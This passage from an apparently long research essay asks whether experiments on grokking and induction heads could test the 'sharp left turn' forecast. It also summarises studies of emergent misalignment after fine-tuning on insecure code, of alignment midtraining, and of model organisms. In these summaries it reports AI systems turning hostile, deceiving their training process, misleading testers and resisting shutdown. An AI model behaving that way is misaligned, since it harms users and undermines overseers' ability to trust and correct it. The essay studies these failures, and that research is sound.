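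By switching the data in step 2, the experimenter partly causes the transition. The experimenter could avoid this by mixing both kinds of prompt from the beginning and delaying the induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the prompt's length. If this holds here, doubling the prompt's length would give the network about four times as long to learn the constraint.

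Results are harder to interpret when the ability fades during training. Suppose that the baseline network follows 95% of new pairings at its peak and 48% later, and that the constrained network outputs Q on 57% of the forbidden prompts at the peak and 29% later. At both points, the constrained network breaks the constraint about 60% as often as its ability allows, so the drop in violations does not show that the constraint has recovered. A test run only at the end of training could find no violations because the network can no longer follow the prompt. The experimenter should therefore report violations relative to the baseline at each point, or use data on which the ability persists.

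The decline also allows a second test. If the constraint fails when the ability appears and works again when the ability fades, the new circuit probably outweighed the refusals without erasing them from the weights.

### Comparison with grokking

| | Modular addition | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the new ability | Unseen entries in one table | Any pairing that appears in the prompt |
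| Control over timing | Weight decay, amount of data, output scale | Prompt length, architecture, mix of prompts |
| Knowledge of the circuit | Complete algorithm in some networks; all 12,769 questions testable | Both heads understood in small networks; quadrillions of possible prompts |
| Regularization | Needed in practice in the standard experiment | Not needed for the heads to form, but affects whether the ability lasts |
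| Cost | Tens of thousands of passes over a small table | 250 steps in the smallest setup; hundreds of thousands to see the ability fade |

Induction heads form without weight decay, which is their most useful difference from grokking. Once refusal training stopped, only the rest of training and the new circuit could weaken the refusals. If the refusals then failed, that would be better evidence of how a new ability affects an old constraint.

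Induction heads also bring the test closer to language models, since they form in language models of many sizes. But they mostly continue patterns in the prompt, and modular addition is still better for measuring exactly where a constraint fails. Since the smallest version of the induction-head experiment needs so few resources, there is a good case for running both.

### When alignment itself changes abruptly

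In both experiments, an ability changes suddenly and the constraint may or may not survive. Researchers have also reported a sudden change in alignment itself during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave no such answers. They call this emergent misalignment.

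According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a small, restricted setup and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. The setup freezes the model and trains only an adapter, a small addition to its weights made of two vectors (lists of numbers). To detect a transition, one can compare the direction a vector moved over the last five training steps with the direction it moves over the next five. A sudden turn suggests that training has started to change the model in a new way.

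Rao and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The vector turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and such turns did not consistently match changes in the model's answers. At first, the model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and then resist further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

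In other studies, the change was more gradual. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model every ten training steps. The versions trained on insecure and secure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, and the gap then widened steadily. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), misalignment increased smoothly as the training loss fell.

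Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saw a sharper change in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its alignment barely changed until step 8 of 40 and then fell steeply. By step 8 it had learned 93% of the insecure coding task, so someone who tested only the coding skill would have seen little change while the model's other answers deteriorated. But only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently after training on insecure code. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, and the misalignment appeared much earlier relative to how much of the task the models had learned.

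The change may also involve no new mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a pattern the model already had, whereas a network that groks addition builds a new circuit.

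Emergent misalignment tests a different part of the sharp left turn. It shows that a model that already has a wide range of abilities can lose a broad alignment property, which no arithmetic network can show. But the failure comes from bad behavior in the training examples, whereas Soares forecasts a failure caused by a leap in ability.

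## Could such an experiment change anyone's mind about the sharp left turn?

An experiment can change someone's mind about the sharp left turn only if they expect different results depending on whether the forecast is right. Several people in the debate have written what they expect or what would change their minds, so we can compare the grokking experiment with their positions before anyone runs it.

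### What Soares would accept

Soares names two kinds of evidence that could weaken the forecast: a technical understanding of intelligence, and seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. Soares does not specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them. A superintelligence that never took the turn would settle the matter, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

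Soares also says in advance that if language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, that will not be much evidence either way. By analogy, chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this does not make a cleverer chimpanzee more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of reproducing. Soares admits that, on his view, most of the advance evidence is already in, so people who doubt the forecast now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late.

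By these standards, a ban that survived the jump would count for very little. Modular addition is hardly the kind of threshold Soares means, and breaking the ban would not benefit the network. In a follow-up post, Soares also expects many of an AI system's gains in ability to come from outside gradient training, just as modern people owe much of their ability to culture and textbooks rather than their genes. In a grokking network, training produces the entire new ability. If the refusals stay in the training set, the process that builds the ability also enforces the ban, a link Soares expects to break.

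Another outcome would bear more directly on Soares's argument. In the follow-up post, Soares offers to go through other people's lists of training methods and to update if one surprises him. Suppose researchers found a way of installing the ban that kept it intact long after the refusals had left the training set, at many strengths of weight decay, and could predict where the method would fail. That method would belong on such a list, and an explanation of how it worked would be a small piece of the technical understanding that Soares asks for.

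The other outcome concerns tools for reading a system's knowledge, which Soares argues may stop working at the turn because the system begins to think in concepts they were not built to decode. An experimenter could test a small version of this by training a simple classifier before the jump to tell from the network's hidden layer whether it is about to refuse, then applying the same classifier after the cleanup. If the classifier no longer worked although the network still refused, one step of Soares's argument would have held in a system without goals. If it still worked, that would be mild evidence against the step.

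### The dispute over evolution

Soares's main example of a sharp left turn is human evolution. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap in ability had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, at two per second. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, passing on even one part in 10,000 of that learning was enough to make culture advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

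On this account, humans leapt ahead because evolution discarded nearly everything individuals learned until culture let people pass it on. AI developers do not train systems this way. Pope writes that to recreate the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

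Pope also objects to treating modern people as a trained system that went wrong in a new environment. People today learn from birth in the modern environment, so they are a new training run on different data. The grokking experiment avoids this objection because it follows one network through continued training and tests the same constraint before and after the jump.

Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for example if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data, but expects most alignment techniques to keep working. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicts that no pair will clash catastrophically. Pope suggests testing this by picking one from each list at random and seeing whether applying the capabilities technique weakens the alignment technique. The grokking experiment is close to this test, with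 refusal training as the alignment technique and further training through the jump as the source of new ability.

Pope expects some interference and thinks that ordinary engineering can fix it, so a ban that faded after the experimenter withdrew the refusals would be only weak evidence against Pope's view. A ban that failed while a fair number of refusals remained in the training set would be stronger evidence, especially if adding more refusals did not restore it. Li and Sreedhar saw something like this when their language model lost its pronoun rule. A ban that lasted, or that returned after a few more refusals, would fit Pope's view. The classifier test would not count against that view, because Pope already expects techniques that depend on a model's internal structure to carry over badly.

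Steven Byrnes (2025) reviewed both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to spread their genes, so Ev gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a taste for sweet food, and tests them in Africa as it was then. They do spread their genes in the test. Ev then leaves and comes back today to find ice cream, birth control and people who spend their days exploring video games. The drives are the same, but people have used their learning to create options that Ev never considered.

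For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the point at which AI systems begin this kind of open-ended learning, generating ideas, judging for themselves which ones make sense, and building on the good ones. Byrnes wrote that the models then available could not do this to any significant degree. Byrnes considers mathematics an easier case because software can check a proof, and fields such as law and military strategy harder because no such check exists.

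Byrnes also explains why abilities might carry over to new situations when goals do not. A learner gets evidence from the world when a belief is false or a plan fails, but nothing comparable when a goal is bad. The grokking experiment has the same imbalance when the refusals are removed from the training set, since a wrong sum still raises the loss but a missing refusal does not. But the experimenter creates this imbalance, so a lost ban would not show how often the imbalance arises in real training.

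Byrnes traces the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, to Beren Millidge and Pope. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. If developers can give an AI system human preferences at all, those preferences should already cover many things that nobody can yet do.

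Of the two arithmetic bans, only the ban on inputs has this property, because the network can follow it on new pairs before it can add. If that ban still held after the jump with no refusals in the training set, and held better than in a network with no jump ahead of it, the result would be a small example in favor of Millidge and Pope's view. If it failed only where the new ability appeared, learning early which inputs to refuse would not have been enough to protect the ban.

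Byrnes concludes that the two sides are partly assuming different amounts of supervision. If people take part in every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, but not if the system learns by itself. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes adds that nobody can settle this by observing language models that have not yet made the turn. The same would apply to an adding network, which has a fixed table of questions and never generates new ones. The test with facts about entities would interest Byrnes more, because a network that learns to chain facts gains a way around its refusals that its training never covered.

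### Motivations that need not be exact

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods produce AI systems with a complicated mix of strange drives, which happen to cause good behavior in training but would lead to disaster in a much more powerful system. In an essay replying to the book, Joe Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange but denies that they have to be exactly right. He argues that only a system trusted to optimize the whole future would need perfect values, while one that follows instructions mainly has to reject dangerous actions, such as resisting shutdown.

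Carlsmith imagines two AI systems. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behavior in training. The second system is harder to predict, but it may still behave honestly in every case that matters. Similarly, certain altered pictures can fool image classifiers but not people, yet the classifiers reliably recognize ordinary new pictures of cats.

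An arithmetic ban resembles the motivation Carlsmith has in mind, because it rules out certain outputs and does not rank outcomes. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that behaves well to mislead its testers from one whose good behavior fails to carry over to new inputs. The adding network could show only the second kind of failure, but Carlsmith wants many more experiments on that kind.

The ambiguous flag constraint would be the most relevant version. The network could learn to refuse flagged questions and later switch to refusing questions whose sum is 7, which are the same questions in the training data. If many networks switched around the time of the jump, concepts that agree in training would be diverging just as ability grew, and Carlsmith should become less hopeful. If nearly all of them kept the intended rule, the result would support Carlsmith. It would also bear on a problem Carlsmith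 leaves open, which is that a system may change its basic concepts so that a constraint defined in the old ones no longer applies.

Carlsmith does not say how many failures would be too many, though the standard for systems that could destroy the world should be far higher than for image classifiers. In arithmetic, a ban that worked on 99% of the 870 held-out pairs would still fail on about nine, and an experimenter could find them all by testing every pair.

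### A worked update

Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often count a model's bad behavior as evidence that alignment is hard but do not count good behavior as evidence that it is easy. This is inconsistent under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a 30% chance of being right. They expect the ban to fail with probability 0.8 if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, they still expect the ban to fail with probability 0.6, because weight decay could erase it anyway. If the experiment is run and the ban fails, their new credence is

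(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

If the ban holds, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.34, or about 18%. Anyone who raises their credence in the forecast after a failure therefore has to lower it after a success. Soares might answer that a ban in a small network is equally likely to fail whether or not the forecast is right. That position is consistent, but it means that a failure would not support the forecast either.

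A failure changes this person's mind so little because they thought it likely whether the forecast was right or wrong. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. To get a larger ratio, an experimenter needs a result that would be surprising if the forecast were wrong. The obvious candidate is a ban that fails in networks that grok but holds in matched networks that learn steadily. Weight decay acts on both, so it would not explain the difference by itself. The numbers in the last two rows of the table are again only illustrative.

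| Result | Chance if the forecast is right | Chance if it is wrong | Credence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban fails | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% |
| The ban holds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 18% |
| The ban fails only in networks that grok | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% |
| Any other pattern | 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% |

Running more seeds does not widen the likelihood ratio in the same way. If ten seeds all lost the ban, and someone multiplied their odds by 0.8 / 0.6 for each, their credence would rise from 30% to 88%. But the ten networks share the same design and weight decay. Their results reliably show that the ban fails in this setup, which the person already thought likely whether or not the forecast was right. Testing a different operation, or a different way of producing the jump, would add more evidence.

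The ratio also shrinks if the person doubts that small networks are a guide to large ones. Suppose they think there is a one-in-four chance that small networks are a guide, and that if they aren't, the ban has a 0.2 probability of failing only in grokking networks, whether or not the forecast is true. The probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 then become 0.225 and 0.175, and the same result raises their credence only to about 36%. That is no higher than the simple failure raised it when they didn't have this doubt.

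It would help if, before the experiment, both sides wrote down the probability they assign to each possible result. If their probabilities are the same, the result can't help settle their disagreement.

### The case for and against small models

Eric Michaud of MIT told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the grokking setup is "like a good model organism" for many aspects of deep learning. Biologists use model organisms such as fruit flies because they are easy to study and share some mechanisms with other animals. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) proposed applying this approach to AI safety by deliberately producing, in a controlled setting, the kinds of failure that could threaten humanity. They argued that researchers had almost no strong empirical evidence about the most worrying risks, such as AI systems that deceive their own training process, and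 that model organisms could provide some.

This argument applies only partly to the grokking experiment, which also produces a failure on purpose to study it, but in a network that adds numbers and can't deceive anyone. Two commenters on the post had doubts even about more realistic experiments. One was skeptical that early model organisms would be strong evidence of what happens outside the laboratory, but thought that later ones would be and that starting with simple ones was a good process. The other wrote that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" are not very informative. If that means giving a model part of what the failure requires, an experimenter who chooses when to withdraw the refusals is doing it too. A later reviewer of the post wrote that this class of experiment had proved very fruitful.

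Nanda, whose work made modular addition the best-understood example of grokking, thinks people often overrate the result. In Nanda's view, its main value was to prove that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network at all. The methods depend heavily on the waves in modular addition and are not much use on real models. Nanda also describes grokking as fragile, since it appears only when the settings are just right and the network trains repeatedly on the same data. A broad ability such as reasoning is more likely to be a mixture of many circuits, each with its own transition, than something a model suddenly groks. If so, many small jumps could add up to gradual progress, and testing one jump would provide little evidence about overall progress.

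Nanda considers research on small algorithmic tasks largely exhausted, except for tasks that capture some property of real models that people care about. The constraint experiment would have to be one of those exceptions. It might capture how the effects of early training have to survive later training that makes a model more capable, but researchers can study this directly in language models.

### Two studies closer to deployed systems

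In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues added a stage of training between a model's pretraining on general text and its training in reasoning. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 invented documents in which AI systems chose the aligned action, a second trained on the same number of documents in which they chose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and related questions, without any safety training, and reached similar levels of general ability.

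This resembles the version of the grokking experiment in which the refusals are removed from the training set. The effect of the early training lasted mainly on questions like those the documents were based on. On multiple-choice questions of that kind, the copy trained on aligned behavior did best and the copy trained on misaligned behavior did worst. The gap was smaller on textbook questions. In more realistic chat tests, the two copies scored about the same on all but two measures, and the copy trained on misaligned behavior did better on one of those. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly.

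Someone who believes in the sharp left turn could point out that good early training did not last. But the bad training faded as well, and on every chat test except one, the models' alignment scores improved during reinforcement learning unrelated to safety. Someone who expects good behavior to erode as ability grows would not have predicted that. Soares could reply that none of these models had taken the turn. The result also mixes two kinds of failure: lessons that later training erased and lessons that never carried over to realistic tests. The OpenAI researchers found that the effect weakened both after reasoning training and on tests less like the documents.

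de la Fuente and Conmy asked directly whether lessons carry over between toy models, model organisms and alignment training. In their simplest toy model, they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. It then boxed only about 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also began with a sentence stating the general rule, the figure rose to about 95%. The idea that stating a reason helps a behavior generalize came from alignment training, and it held in the toy model. But a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes raised the figure to 62.5%, which they could not explain.

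Another experiment measured how much of an alignment behavior survives later harmless training in a larger model. At the worst point, the later training had erased 88% of the improvement in a version that had only alignment training, compared with 39% in a version first trained on documents about the intended principles. These are single runs, so the exact figures could change with another seed.

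The two studies seem to disagree about whether early documents help, but they tested different things. OpenAI's models had no alignment training after the documents and then went through reinforcement learning. De la Fuente and Conmy's models had alignment training after the documents, and their later training was supervised, meaning they learned to imitate written answers. De la Fuente and Conmy name whether the effect survives reinforcement learning as an important next question.

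For most people in this debate, either study should count for more than a result in modular addition, because the models are much closer to the systems they worry about. But neither study involved a sudden change of mechanism or could test every possible input, and experiments on arithmetic networks can do both. The boxing result also points to a limit of arithmetic networks, which can't read a sentence that states a rule, so an experimenter couldn't use them to test whether explaining a constraint helps it survive.

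de la Fuente and Conmy concede that none of their transfers was especially surprising, but they see confirmation in several settings as the reason one can rely on a lesson. A finding from the grokking experiment could go through the same process. If keeping one refusal in twenty in the training set turned out to protect a ban through the jump, the next step would be to try the same proportion in a language model.
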